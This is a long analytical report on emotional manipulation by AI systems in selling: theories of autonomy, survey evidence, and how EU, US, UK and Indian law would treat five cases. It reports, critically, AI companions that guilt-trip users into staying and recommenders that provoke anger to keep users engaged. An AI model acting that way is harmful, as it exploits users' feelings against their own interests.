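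Crisp (1987), in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, replied that many people also don't want others to manipulate them without their knowledge and for no good reason. In Aylsworth's illustration, a man is happy to want a Coca-Cola, but he wants it because an advert led him to link the drink with youth without his noticing. That desire conflicts with his wish not to be manipulated. Crisp added that making a choice means weighing reasons, and nobody can weigh an association they don't know about.

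Arrington mentions a New Orleans department store that mixed warnings against shoplifting into its Muzak, too faintly for anyone to hear consciously, and reported a dramatic drop in theft. He and Crisp would probably disagree about whether this violated shoppers' autonomy. Arrington thinks hidden messages usually leave autonomy intact, because the desires they stir up needn't conflict with the ones people know they have. On Crisp's view, honest shoppers could object to the method unless they accepted that preventing theft was a good reason for it.

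They also disagree about control. Arrington says a controller intends to make sure that everything needed for the action is in place, whereas an advertiser relies on wishes the customer already has. Crisp answers with the example of an evil genius who uses mind control to make someone dance a jig, partly by exploiting a desire the dancer already had. The genius surely controls the dancer. Arrington could agree, because Arrington's definition only requires a controller to supply whatever is missing. But a service that plays an advert to a sad listener can only make a purchase more likely, not ensure it, so hardly any advert would violate autonomy if control were the test.

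Aylsworth thinks Crisp's objection condemns too much, and compares two social media users. To keep Maya reading and looking at adverts, her sites show her stories and adverts that play on her unconscious fears, and she buys things she doesn't need. Ricardo tells his favourite site that he wants to read a wider range of views, but keeps returning to the same few partisan outlets. The site then shows him adverts that subtly suggest that reading widely will make him more attractive, and they work without his realising why.

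The sites manipulated both of them through motives they weren't aware of. But Ricardo's site was helping him do something he had said he wanted, and he might not mind the manipulation when he found out. Aylsworth concludes that we should ask whether people would accept both the end and the means. If Ricardo was glad to read more widely but resented the site's appeal to his vanity, the site would have violated his autonomy.

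Crisp's position is closer to Aylsworth's than it first appears. Crisp describes a desire not to be manipulated "for no good reason", and accepts that audiences can consent to a skilful actor manipulating their emotions. The two still disagree, mostly about what counts as a good reason. For Aylsworth, it is one that the person would accept, and few people would accept a stranger's wish to make money as a reason for giving them new desires. So although Aylsworth's theory is more permissive, it still rules out most of today's manipulative advertising.

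### How the desire came about

Frankfurt's test depends only on what a person wants now. A clever enough manipulator could create both a desire and the person's approval of it, and the desire would pass the test. The test also uses one desire to approve another, but the approving desire may itself need approval from a third, and so on without end.

John Christman proposed in 1991 that we look at a desire's history instead. A desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist its development when paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention. Nothing can have inhibited their ability to reflect, and their reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. Aylsworth's treatment of Ricardo is based on this theory. Its conditions are weak enough for ordinary shoppers to meet, but young children probably can't.

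Aylsworth gives the example of a language-learning app that sends notifications about streaks. The notifications are an attempt to manipulate the user, but someone who wants to learn German may welcome them. An exercise app is harder to judge. Its users may endorse the reminders and the goal of exercising, yet have that goal only because they absorbed an unhealthy ideal of how bodies should look. To be sure that their desire to exercise is autonomous, they would have to examine the reminders and also where the goal came from.

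The theory's main practical problem is that it often depends on what someone would have thought, which we can't observe directly. Asking people afterwards is an imperfect substitute. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most people who had wanted their book still wanted it after learning that a chatbot had steered them towards it. We can't tell from this whether they accepted the steering, because they could have hated it and still wanted the book.

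The theory also means that the same advert can violate one person's autonomy and not another's. Aylsworth accepts this because reasonable people differ about which influences they mind. A company therefore can't know in advance whom it will wrong unless it asks them.

Relational theories hold that autonomy also depends on a person's relationships and social circumstances. Some defenders, such as Natalie Stoljar, argue that a desire can meet every condition on how it was formed and still not be autonomous, for instance because it reflects an oppressive idea of what women should be like. On a relational view, it matters whether the user in case E has anyone to talk to besides the AI companion. A user with many friends can easily ignore a chatbot's complaint that it will be lonely, but one who relies on it for company risks losing more by offending it, or may feel that they do.

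This view explains why the same message can harm one user more than another, which a theory based only on people's mental states might miss. But it could become patronising. Lonely people can know what they want, and a theory that implied otherwise would give others an excuse to overrule them.

### Autonomy and free will

Autonomy is easy to confuse with free will in the metaphysical sense, which concerns whether people could ever have chosen differently, given everything that had happened up to that moment. If earlier events settle every choice, and this rules out free will, a shopper in a silent shop has no more free will than one listening to a slow ballad. If people do have free will, it is hard to see how a ballad could remove it.

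Music, adverts and chatbots can threaten people's autonomy, which comes in degrees. People can lose autonomy whether or not they have free will. Even if physics determined every choice, wanting something you are glad to want would still differ from having an urge you would reject if you knew its origin.

Some philosophers use "free will" to mean something much closer to autonomy. Frankfurt introduced the idea of desires about desires in an article on freedom of the will, and Arrington counts a choice as free if the person would have responded to a good reason to choose differently. An advert could threaten free will in this sense if it created an urge that no reason could overcome, but none of the experiments on music and interface design described earlier found such an urge.

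In an argument about free will, Derk Pereboom says that if neuroscientists secretly caused someone's decision, that person wouldn't be responsible for it, and that decisions with ordinary causes beyond our control are no different. People who accept this argument can still object that a shop's playlist leads customers to act on desires they would disown, but not that it takes away responsibility the customers would otherwise have had.

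People can feel free without being autonomous. Farina cites experiments by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley in which people said they had willed an action that they hadn't. Researchers who study technology don't always separate this feeling from actual autonomy. Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023), in *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, reviewed 161 papers and found that "autonomy" and "agency" could mean a sense of causing something, real influence over a situation, or results that match a person's values. Few of the papers gave a specific definition, and those on games, social media and entertainment usually dealt with how free people felt. A streaming service may be shaping what its users want even if they all feel in control.

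### Four tests for cases B and C

The most obvious difference between the two cases is consent. The listener in B asked the service to change their mood, while the listener in C didn't. Asking for this is normal. De Aguiar (2024), in *Music and Affectivity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that many streaming services promise playlists and soundscapes that produce particular feelings. People have also long gone to sad films to cry.

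But consent covers only what the person agreed to. Suppose the service in B cheers the listener up and then plays an advert for a holiday, because it has learned that cheerful people spend more. The listener agreed to the songs but not to this use of the mood they produced. Or suppose the terms of the service in C said it "may use listening activity to personalise advertising". Most people who clicked "accept" would not realise that this meant waiting until they were miserable to advertise to them.

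Influencing someone's emotions without their consent doesn't always violate their autonomy. Suppose someone is sad, and a friend notices and puts on their favourite record without asking. The sad person would almost certainly be happy for the friend to do this, and on Christman's theory that is enough for the friend to have respected their autonomy.

The two cases also differ in whether the listener can notice the influence and leave. The listener in B can stop the music at any time, whereas the listener in C can turn off the advert but can't tell why it came when it did. A label such as "You are hearing this because your song choices suggest you are sad", with a button to turn the feature off, could fix this. That would give people a real chance to object, although many might leave the feature on out of habit.

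Yet people can give up the ability to leave without losing their autonomy. Someone who wants to spend less time on their phone might install an app that locks it until morning because they know they will want to unlock it at midnight. The ability to leave also protects people only if leaving is easy. In case E, the user can see the companion's message and close the app, but the message is designed to make closing it unpleasant.

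It also matters whose purpose the influence serves. A service can make money and still do what its users want, as Ricardo's did, so we learn more from what it does when those goals conflict. The service in B might discover that cheerful songs make people feel well enough to go out, while slightly wistful ones keep them listening for another hour. If it plays the wistful ones, it is no longer doing what the listener asked, even though nothing looks different from the outside and the listener may be grateful for the music.

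In C, the service works for the advertiser from the start, but not every timed advert is a violation. A grieving listener may be grateful for the bereavement group's advert, even though the group paid for the timing. Many people would object, though, if they learned that a company had waited for them to feel low because they would then be easier to sell to.

B also takes place when the listener is feeling low, so the vulnerable moment alone can't be what makes C wrong. A low mood matters most if it stops people from reflecting properly, because their acceptance then counts for less under Christman's theory. The mood experiments don't establish how often that happens, but a person may agree at midnight to something they would refuse the next morning.

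None of the four conditions works alone, but they help us guess what people would accept. The service in B fails if it quietly pursues a different goal from the one the listener set. The service in C passes for listeners who understood the timing and agreed to it, or who would have done so. It violates the autonomy of people who bought something because of the timing and would have objected to it. Those who ignored the advert didn't act on an unwanted desire, though they can still complain that the company tried to give them one.

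### Does accurate emotion reading restrict agency?

Farina argues that software that reads emotions well could restrict people's ability to govern themselves. On this argument, a suitably designed AI system can manipulate people's emotions and behaviour, and because emotions affect how people deliberate, it can interfere with their deliberation. Since deliberation justifies calling a person autonomous, this interference can restrict their autonomy.

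Farina uses "deliberation" to mean checking whether your motives fit your beliefs and desires, and correcting them if they don't. Two theories describe how emotions could be involved. On the first, which Farina links to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, a moral judgement is an emotional reaction, and reasoning only finds a justification for it afterwards. On the second, from the philosopher Christine Tappolet, emotions draw people's attention to what they value, and so help them act on it.

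Farina imagines a recommender system that has to increase the time a user spends on a platform. It learns that the user stays longer when angry. It has also recorded that an article once provoked them into posting a comment and arguing with the replies, so it recommends something similar. People normally control their emotions partly by choosing where they go and whom they see. For example, someone might avoid an acquaintance whose racist remarks make them furious. A feed that selects content because it makes the user angry takes away some of that control.

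One objection is that nobody forces the user to read the article. Farina replies that surroundings can strongly affect behaviour even when people are free to act differently, and cites studies such as Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience and the Stanford prison experiment. The prison experiment is poor evidence, since later critics found that the researchers had coached the guards. The general point holds without it, but a recommended article is a much weaker influence than an experimenter standing in the room giving orders.

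A more serious objection is that if reasoning only justifies what people already feel, as Haidt's theory holds, then it wasn't guiding their choices before they used the recommender, and the recommender can't have taken that guidance away. Farina's argument works better with Tappolet's theory. If anger normally alerts people to something they care about, a system that provokes it for profit can make a trivial quarrel seem important and distract them from things they value more.

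Another problem with the argument is that affecting deliberation doesn't always restrict it. A friend who calms someone down before a difficult decision changes their emotions and probably helps them think. Farina accepts that software could do the same, for instance by warning people whose emotions become dangerously intense. Farina says the restriction becomes a problem if the person wouldn't consent to it, doesn't know about it, or knows that software is reading their emotions but not why. These conditions largely distinguish help from harm, and they are close to Aylsworth's question about what people would accept.

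The accuracy of emotion reading may matter less than the argument suggests, because a recommender, like the advert system in the earlier example, could learn to exploit an emotion without recognising it. More accurate reading would make such a system more effective, but it could equally improve a system that helps people calm down.

### Can many small influences add up?

When a companion app hinted that it had one more thing to say, people kept chatting for about 82 seconds longer than they did after a neutral farewell. If that happened every night, it would add up to about eight hours a year. That total measures the time the company gained, but it doesn't show that anyone lost their autonomy. Few people would say that an extra minute and a half took away control of their life, and most spend far more than eight hours a year on things they don't care about.

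Small influences could still violate a person's autonomy together even if none does alone. People have limited attention, so a shopper who could recognize any one trick may not have the energy to look for fifty. Christman's test may also give a different result for a series of influences than for each one. A listener might not mind any single recommendation, but might be dismayed to learn that a year of them had replaced the music they loved with whatever kept them listening longest.

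Aylsworth summarises a more ambitious argument that Richard Lippke made in 1989. Adverts promote particular products, but together they also promote the idea that buying things makes people happy. If people accept that idea, they will judge their desires by it and find nothing wrong with them. Those desires would then pass Frankfurt's test because advertising had taught people to approve of them.

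Andrew Sneddon similarly argued in 2001 that advertising weakens what he calls deep autonomy, the ability to question one's whole idea of a good life. Anne Cunningham objected that on this view almost nobody is autonomous, since committed Catholics, for example, rarely question their idea of a good life. Aylsworth thinks this objection may misrepresent Sneddon. Autonomy comes in degrees, and someone can have the ability to question an ideology without constantly using it. A Catholic who chose the faith after thinking about the alternatives could be highly autonomous.

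Lippke and Sneddon may be right, but their claim is hard to test because almost everyone now has grown up with adverts. The nearest evidence concerns politics. *On manipulation by emotional AI* describes studies that changed what people saw on Meta's platforms for three months during the 2020 American election. The changes greatly affected what people did online but had no measurable effect on their political attitudes. This shows that a feed can change people's behaviour considerably without changing their opinions, at least for a while. It doesn't refute Lippke, because three months late in a campaign is short compared with a lifetime of adverts.

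Responsibility is also easier to assign when one company is behind all the influence. A streaming service that chooses every song and advert a listener hears can be responsible for the whole series. If the pressure comes from 200 unrelated companies, each may have done very little, although the person affected is no better off.

### What people say they accept

Surveys can show how many people object to these influences, but they have mostly covered other topics. *On manipulation by emotional AI* surveyed a representative sample of 2,068 British adults online from 29 June to 1 July 2022. The survey described ten uses of technology that tries to measure emotions and included questions about manipulation for two. In one, deepfakes and automated social media accounts spread emotional messages. In the other, a toy talks to children, infers their emotions from their tone of voice and might try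 to cheer them up.

| What the survey asked about | Result |
|---|---|
| Using deepfakes and automated accounts to promote political and social causes | 19% comfortable, 59% uncomfortable |
| Whether these tools make it harder to know what is real or popular | Nearly three-quarters concerned |
| A toy that responds to a child's emotions | 38% comfortable, 34% uncomfortable, 28% unsure |
| What the toy might say to the child or advise | 63% concerned |
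| Where the data about the child's emotions would go | 68% concerned |

The last question is the most relevant to selling because its example was advertisers trying to sell the child more toys. But it also covered who could access the data, so some people may have been worried about privacy rather than adverts. Similarly, people could agree with the question about comfort only if they also agreed that they wished they'd had such toys themselves. People can spread deepfakes without measuring anyone's emotions, so we can learn little about emotion-aware systems from the answers about deepfakes.

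In the focus groups that preceded the survey, participants discussed a story about emotion-reading technology in everyday life. Theo objected to letting software manipulate feelings: "It's a human emotion. We own it." Ron suspected that a toy would detect when a child stumbled over words and then promote a product to help with reading. Ron's example closely resembles case C, with a worried parent as the customer.

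The story also included a digital music service, but the concerns about manipulation came up in discussions of social media and toys. This fits the idea that people are relaxed about music that responds to their mood, as in case B, but it doesn't show that they would be relaxed about a music service that sold information about their sadness to advertisers. A 2024 study came closer to that question by having 22 people discuss an imagined mood plugin for Spotify. A group that small can reveal people's reasons but can't show how common they are, and none of the participants had used the plugin.

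People may also misjudge how much a service influences them. The University of Melbourne's *Spotify Wrapped Unpacked* describes a project on how free young people feel when they use music apps. People don't reliably remember their music choices, so the researchers show participants their Spotify listening histories during interviews. Someone who insists that they choose their own music might reconsider after seeing that the app picked most of it.

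Opinions like these matter more on Aylsworth's account than on most theories, because autonomy depends on what each person would accept for themselves. A majority therefore can't consent for everyone else. If 90% of listeners were happy for adverts to follow their moods, the service could still violate the autonomy of the other 10%. The survey is better at showing when a company can't assume consent. When two-thirds of adults worry about where a child's emotional data will go, a toymaker can't reasonably assume that parents would agree to whatever it does with that data.

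Younger adults were more comfortable than older ones with both technologies. They may understand the technologies better, or have found them harmless. But if Lippke is right, people who grow up with an influence may also learn to accept it, and a survey can't show which explanation is correct.

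## What does the law already forbid?

EU and US laws mainly forbid sellers from deceiving customers, hiding terms from them, or making it hard to refuse or cancel. Few rules stop a seller from influencing buyers' feelings if everything it tells them is true. A service that times an honest advert for when a listener is sad, as in case C, probably doesn't break the EU's ban on manipulative AI, because that ban covers only serious harm. It is more likely to break EU rules on unfair selling or personal data, and it may not break any US rules.

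### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed other parts of the Act and added bans on AI systems that make certain sexual images. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows no change to the wording on manipulation.

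The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) break the ban into four conditions, all of which a case has to meet:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they wouldn't otherwise have made.
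4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The first condition excludes case A if the manager chooses the slow music without AI.

The second condition is fairly easy to meet. The guidelines' examples include background audio that makes people anxious and a system that distorts their sense of time. They also include influence that people notice but can't resist, so the manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. It doesn't have to be intended either. A system that picked up manipulative techniques from its training data can meet the condition, although the guidelines make an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider has taken proper precautions. The provider of a companion app therefore couldn't escape the ban just by showing that nobody had planned the app's guilt-inducing farewells.

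In one of the guidelines' examples, which closely resembles case C, a hidden system infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. The guidelines call this manipulation and contrast it with a system that openly analyses customers' emotions to help them. They say an app that uses subliminal techniques to teach a language isn't manipulative if its users know about the techniques and freely agree to them. This also supports the view that case B isn't manipulative, since the listener asked for cheerful songs.

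To meet the third condition in the earlier invented example, a regulator would have to show that the timing of the "treat yourself" advert impaired sad listeners' ability to decide. Showing that the advert changed what about three in every hundred of them did would not be enough, because a good argument could have the same effect. The experiments on mood and judgement offer little evidence of impairment. The regulator could assess impairment using the reactions of an average person in the target group or, if the influence was highly personalised, those of one individual.

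### Why most purchases fall outside it

The fourth condition probably excludes most ordinary purchases. The Act doesn't define significant harm, but the guidelines interpret it as a significant adverse effect on someone's physical health, mental health or finances. The guidelines suggest looking at how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

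Suppose a sad listener buys a €20 scarf because of a well-timed advert. The loss is small, and people in the EU can usually return online purchases within 14 days. If a million listeners each waste €5, the total loss is €5 million, and the number of people affected counts towards significance. But the guidelines also require the effect on individuals to be material and significant in each case, and a €5 loss isn't. The seller could therefore make a lot of money without causing the kind of harm the ban covers.

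Repeated small losses to one person, however, can add up to significant harm, because the guidelines count cumulative effects. This could easily happen if a system learned that someone gambled when they were lonely and sent them offers every night. The guidelines also give the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour. The ban doesn't cover a companion app that merely makes itself more engaging, or a music service that detects listeners' moods and plays songs to match, as long as the service avoids playing them too many depressing songs.

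Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the guidelines, the ban should be read narrowly because the penalties are so heavy. The guidelines aren't binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively. There appears to be no judgment yet on how much harm a manipulated purchase has to cause for the ban to apply.

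### Children, poverty and loneliness

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has the same threshold of significant harm but doesn't require the system to impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission says this is because these people are already less able to protect themselves.

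The European Commission gives the example of an algorithm that advertises predatory loans to people in poor neighbourhoods who are desperate for money. Another example is a game that studies how each child plays and uses unpredictable rewards to keep them playing compulsively. Temporary unemployment and heavy debt can count as a specific economic situation, but loneliness can't, because anyone can be lonely. A lonely adult therefore has to rely on the general ban on manipulation.

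Age could decide case C. Harm that a regulator would tolerate for adults may be significant for children, and the guidelines mention body dissatisfaction and eating disorders among the possible harms. A former Facebook executive alleged that girls were shown beauty adverts after they deleted selfies. If an AI system did this, the ban would be much more likely to apply than if it sold a scarf to a sad adult.

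### Telling people that software is reading their emotions

The AI Act bans software that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. This protects staff but not customers. A call centre can't use such software to track whether its employees are angry, but it can use it to detect angry callers. The guidelines say the ban doesn't cover emotion recognition in marketing, including "intelligent billboards".

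Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) of the AI Act has required businesses to tell customers when they use emotion recognition on them. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me* explains that the July amendment left the Act's transparency duties largely untouched but postponed most of the rules for "high-risk" AI to December 2027. Emotion recognition is on the high-risk list, so businesses that use it don't yet have to meet the stricter requirements, such as those on human oversight.

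The notice can be very short. In guidelines from July, the European Commission (2026) suggests a pop-up before a computer game or a sign at the entrance to a room. The notice has to reach people, including children, by the time the system first reads their emotions. Cameras like the ones on São Paulo's metro platforms would need such a notice in the EU. But the AI Act doesn't require the business to say why it is reading people's emotions. A passenger could learn that a screen was detecting their mood without learning that it used their mood to choose adverts, although data protection law may require the business to explain that too. Giving notice also doesn't make an otherwise unlawful system lawful.

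### Why playlists and text don't count as biometric

These rules on emotion recognition apply only if the system uses biometric data. The AI Act defines this as personal data from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Faces and voices clearly qualify, as does a heart rate from a watch. Unlike the definition in EU data protection law, this one doesn't require that the system can identify the person.

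The European Commission explains "behavioural" biometrics as distinctive movements, gestures and motor skills, such as a person's walk or typing rhythm. It also excludes social media activity from biometric categorisation, a related term that rests on the same definition. A list of the songs someone played or skipped records their choices rather than how their body moved, so a mood inferred from it is very probably outside the definition. The Commission doesn't discuss playlists directly in its guidelines.

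Software uses biometric data if it infers emotion from how someone strikes the keys, but not if it infers it from the words they write. So a user who types "I feel awful tonight" to a chatbot gets no notice under Article 50(3), while one who says it aloud should get one if the software analyses their tone of voice. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) make a similar distinction for AI companions. Companions that work through language aren't specifically on the high-risk list, but one that inferred emotions from voice or video calls could be.

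This leaves the less intrusive signals lightly regulated, but they aren't necessarily less revealing. In El-Tawil and colleagues' tests, people's words sometimes revealed more about their feelings than the sound of their voices did. A company that wanted to profit from customers' moods might do better to analyze their words than their voices, and it would have fewer duties under the AI Act if it did.

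### The general law on unfair selling

The UCPD, the EU's 2005 directive on unfair selling, is probably a better fit for most of the five cases. It applies with or without AI and does not require significant harm. Each member state implements it through its own law. Its general clause, Article 5, makes a commercial practice unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour, or is likely to. Professional diligence roughly means the care and honesty that customers can reasonably expect from a trader.

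The directive also describes particular kinds of unfairness, including misleading people. Its blacklist bans falsely claiming that an offer will end very soon in order to rush customers, so "Only 2 left in stock" is unlawful if the seller knows the warehouse is full. According to the Court of Justice, even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions, so a true notice doesn't fully protect a seller.

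The law also forbids aggressive practices, in which a trader uses harassment, coercion or "undue influence" and significantly impairs the consumer's freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to pressure someone, even without threatening force. The blacklist specifically bans guilt-tripping customers by telling them that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk unless they buy.

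The Court of Justice considered a similar kind of pressure in a 2019 case about the phone company Orange Polska. Couriers brought contracts to customers' homes and waited for them to sign. The Court held that this practice wasn't automatically aggressive, but could become so if the courier pressured the customer, for instance by saying that a refusal might earn the courier a bad assessment at work. Although no contract has to be signed, a companion that tells a user it will be lonely makes a comparable appeal.

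That difference may not matter, because the directive protects "transactional decisions". In its 2021 guidance, the Commission interprets these to include continuing to use a service or scrolling through a feed, so staying in a chat could count. A regulator would still have to show that the company held a position of power over the user. That would be easier to show if the user had confided in the same companion every night for a year than if they had just started using it.

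To decide whether the practice in Case C is aggressive, a court would consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A bereavement might be serious enough, but a bad day probably isn't. The seller could also argue that it never knew any particular listener was sad, because it had only predictions, and most of the flags in the earlier example were wrong. A court might reply that it is enough to know that listeners are probably sad and to choose adverts for them on that basis. The 2021 guidance supports this stricter view, at least for young people. Its examples of potentially unlawful practices include a trader identifying that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and timing emotional adverts to that mood.

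### Who is the average consumer?

Courts judge most practices by their likely effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Judges decide how this consumer would typically react, so a regulator doesn't need to prove that a certain percentage of customers fell for a design.

This standard could make it hard to challenge a shaming refusal button, because a careful shopper can read the words, find them silly and click it anyway. The SusBench experiment would help the seller, since its participants usually avoided confirmshaming. A court could still find the button unfair, perhaps because customers were choosing in a hurry or had to find it among several screens.

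In 2024 the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. The case concerned Compass Banca, an Italian bank that offered customers a loan and an unrelated insurance policy at the same time. The Court held that offering the two products together is not always unfair. Judges can therefore take such biases into account, but someone has to show that the practice is likely to distort consumers' decisions in the case at hand.

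The directive gives more protection to groups who are particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, provided that the trader could reasonably foresee the effect on them. A temporary low mood isn't on that list. However, the 2021 guidance suggests that a highly personalised practice can be judged from the perspective of the person who received it. If courts accept that, a seller who adapted an advert to one sad listener couldn't defend it by arguing that cheerful people would have ignored it.

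### A ban on dark patterns with a large gap

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. This broad ban has two important limits, which EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes. It applies only to online platforms, and it doesn't apply to practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) or data protection law already covers.

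An online platform stores content from its users and makes it public, as a social network or a marketplace does. A shop that sells its own coats on its own website isn't a platform, so Article 25 doesn't apply to its refusal button. If a marketplace used the same button to sell its own membership scheme, the UCPD would cover the practice, so Article 25 wouldn't apply. A private conversation with an AI companion isn't public, but an app where users publish characters for others may partly count as a platform.

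In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for breaching Article 25's ban on deceptive design. Anyone could buy X's blue tick, which misled users about which accounts X had really verified. Article 25 still leaves a gap for ordinary sales interfaces, which is one reason for the proposed Digital Fairness Act (DFA).

### Personal data and moods

A service that infers moods must also comply with the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. The GDPR defines profiling as automatically using personal data to evaluate things about someone, such as their preferences or behaviour. This includes guessing a listener's mood from their songs, so playlists are regulated despite the gap in the AI Act's biometric definition.

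The GDPR allows a company to profile people only if it has a legal basis, such as consent. The company must also tell people what it uses their data for, and stop profiling them for direct marketing if they object. Some companies rely on their "legitimate interests" instead of consent, which requires them to weigh those interests against people's rights. In 2023 the Court of Justice decided that Meta couldn't rely on legitimate interests for personalised advertising that used data from people's activity outside its own services. A music service that used only its own listening records would have a better argument. But few listeners expect those records to reveal when sadness makes them likely to buy something, and this would count against the company.

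The strictest rules protect special categories of data, including data about health. Depression is a health condition and sadness isn't, but a company might infer either from the same late-night playlists. If it labelled listeners as "probably depressed", it would usually need their explicit consent. The Digital Services Act goes further by banning online platforms from showing adverts that use profiling based on special categories, or any profiling-based adverts to users they are reasonably certain are minors.

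In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints over its use of AI to analyse customers' emotions in recorded service calls. The bank did this partly to identify dissatisfied callers and decide whom to contact first. The authority found that the bank hadn't properly told customers about the analysis or justified it. The authority didn't have to prove that the bank had manipulated anyone or that a customer had lost money, which makes data protection law much easier to enforce here than the AI Act's ban.

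In 2025, Italy's authority used the same law to fine Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million for reasons including processing users' data without a valid legal basis and failing to check their ages. The decision did not address what Replika said to users who tried to leave.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal law on manipulation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mostly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

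The FTC counts a small loss to each of many people as substantial injury. Taking five dollars from each of a million customers could therefore be enough, though it probably wouldn't be under the European Commission's reading of the AI Act. But the FTC also said in its 1980 policy statement that emotional effects don't ordinarily make a practice unfair, so making someone feel guilty wouldn't ordinarily count unless it led to a more tangible harm.

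Most emotional designs also fail one of the other conditions. Customers can reasonably avoid an unwanted offer by clicking a visible button to decline it, even if the button's wording shames them. They can't avoid an advert whose timing they don't know about, but the FTC would struggle to show that it injured them if they paid the advertised price and got what they ordered. Deception would be easier to prove, for example if a music service promised not to use people's moods for advertising and then did so, since many listeners care about this.

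In the largest recent case, the FTC sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it had signed people up for its Prime subscription service without their proper consent and deliberately made cancelling difficult. The agency relied on Section 5 and a 2010 law on online subscriptions, which requires sellers to disclose the terms, get informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. In September 2025, shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the 2010 law by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. A few days into the trial, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing, including $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, or about $43 each.

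The settlement requires a clear button for declining Prime, and the FTC announced that Amazon could no longer use one reading "No, I don't want Free Shipping". The button in case D has very similar wording. However, the settlement binds only Amazon, and the judge ruled on billing details, so no court has decided whether a shaming button is unlawful by itself. The case was strong mainly because people had paid for subscriptions they didn't want or couldn't easily cancel. This fits the experimental evidence that hidden information and obstruction work better than shame.

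### State laws on dark patterns and companions

Several states define dark patterns in their privacy laws. In California, an interface counts as one if it has the substantial effect of impairing users' autonomy or choice, and agreement obtained through one isn't valid consent. Under Colorado's rules, companies should avoid emotionally manipulative language when asking for consent. These laws cover people's choices about their data, so they could invalidate consent to tracking if the button for declining shamed users, but they wouldn't apply to the same button on an offer of insurance. A state would have to challenge that button under its general law against unfair or deceptive selling.

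Many state privacy laws also let people opt out of targeted advertising, but they commonly define it as advertising based on a person's activity across different companies' sites and apps. Adverts that a music service timed using only its own listening records would often fall outside that definition. Washington State's health privacy law is stricter because it covers health information that companies infer from other data, so a company that guessed which listeners were depressed might need their consent.

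New York and California have laws specifically about AI companions. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to respond to signs that a user is suicidal and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide. It also requires companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break, and it allows people to sue if a violation injures them.

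Neither law forbids a companion from telling an adult that it will be lonely. The reminders may not help much. Chen and Hiniker's interviews suggest that people can feel responsible for something they know isn't a person.

### The United Kingdom and India

The UK replaced its version of the UCPD in April 2025 with rules in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The main tests are similar, but people can now count as vulnerable because of their circumstances, which could include grief and perhaps loneliness. The Competition and Markets Authority can also fine companies up to 10% of their global turnover without going to court first.

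India's 2023 guidelines are more direct. They list 13 dark patterns, including false urgency, nagging and confirmshaming, which they define as using words, video, audio or any other means to create fear, shame, ridicule or guilt so that a user buys something or continues a subscription. This definition clearly covers case D. It could also cover a companion that makes a user feel guilty about cancelling, but probably not one that only prolongs an evening's chat.

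### How the five cases would probably turn out

The table assumes that the users are adults and that the companies' factual claims about their products are true. None of the five cases has an exact precedent, so the verdicts are predictions.

| Case | EU law | US law | Tested in court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Slow music for everyone | Lawful. Hearing slow music hardly impairs anyone's freedom to choose. | Lawful. The shop deceives nobody and causes no substantial injury. | Untested, but there is little doubt |
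| (B) Cheerful songs on request | Lawful if the service handles the data properly. It must give notice if it also reads emotions from a voice or face. | Lawful if the service keeps its promises about data. | Untested |
| (C) Advert timed to inferred sadness | Probably outside the AI Act's ban unless the harm is serious. Possibly unfair under the UCPD, and probably unlawful under the GDPR if the service hides the profiling. | Probably lawful unless the company misleads people about its use of data. State health privacy laws may apply if it infers depression. | Untested. The Hungarian fine concerned call analysis, not adverts. |
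| (D) Shaming refusal button | Uncertain under the UCPD. Unlawful more often if the page also hides or obstructs the refusal. | Probably lawful by itself, but risky as part of a confusing sign-up. | Untested by itself. Amazon settled. |
| (E) Companion that makes a user feel guilty for leaving | Possibly aggressive under the UCPD if the user depends on it. The AI Act's ban could apply if serious psychological harm is likely. | Probably lawful by itself. State companion laws require safeguards but don't ban the guilt trip. | Untested. The Replika fine concerned data and age checks. |

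## What further rules and design standards have been proposed?

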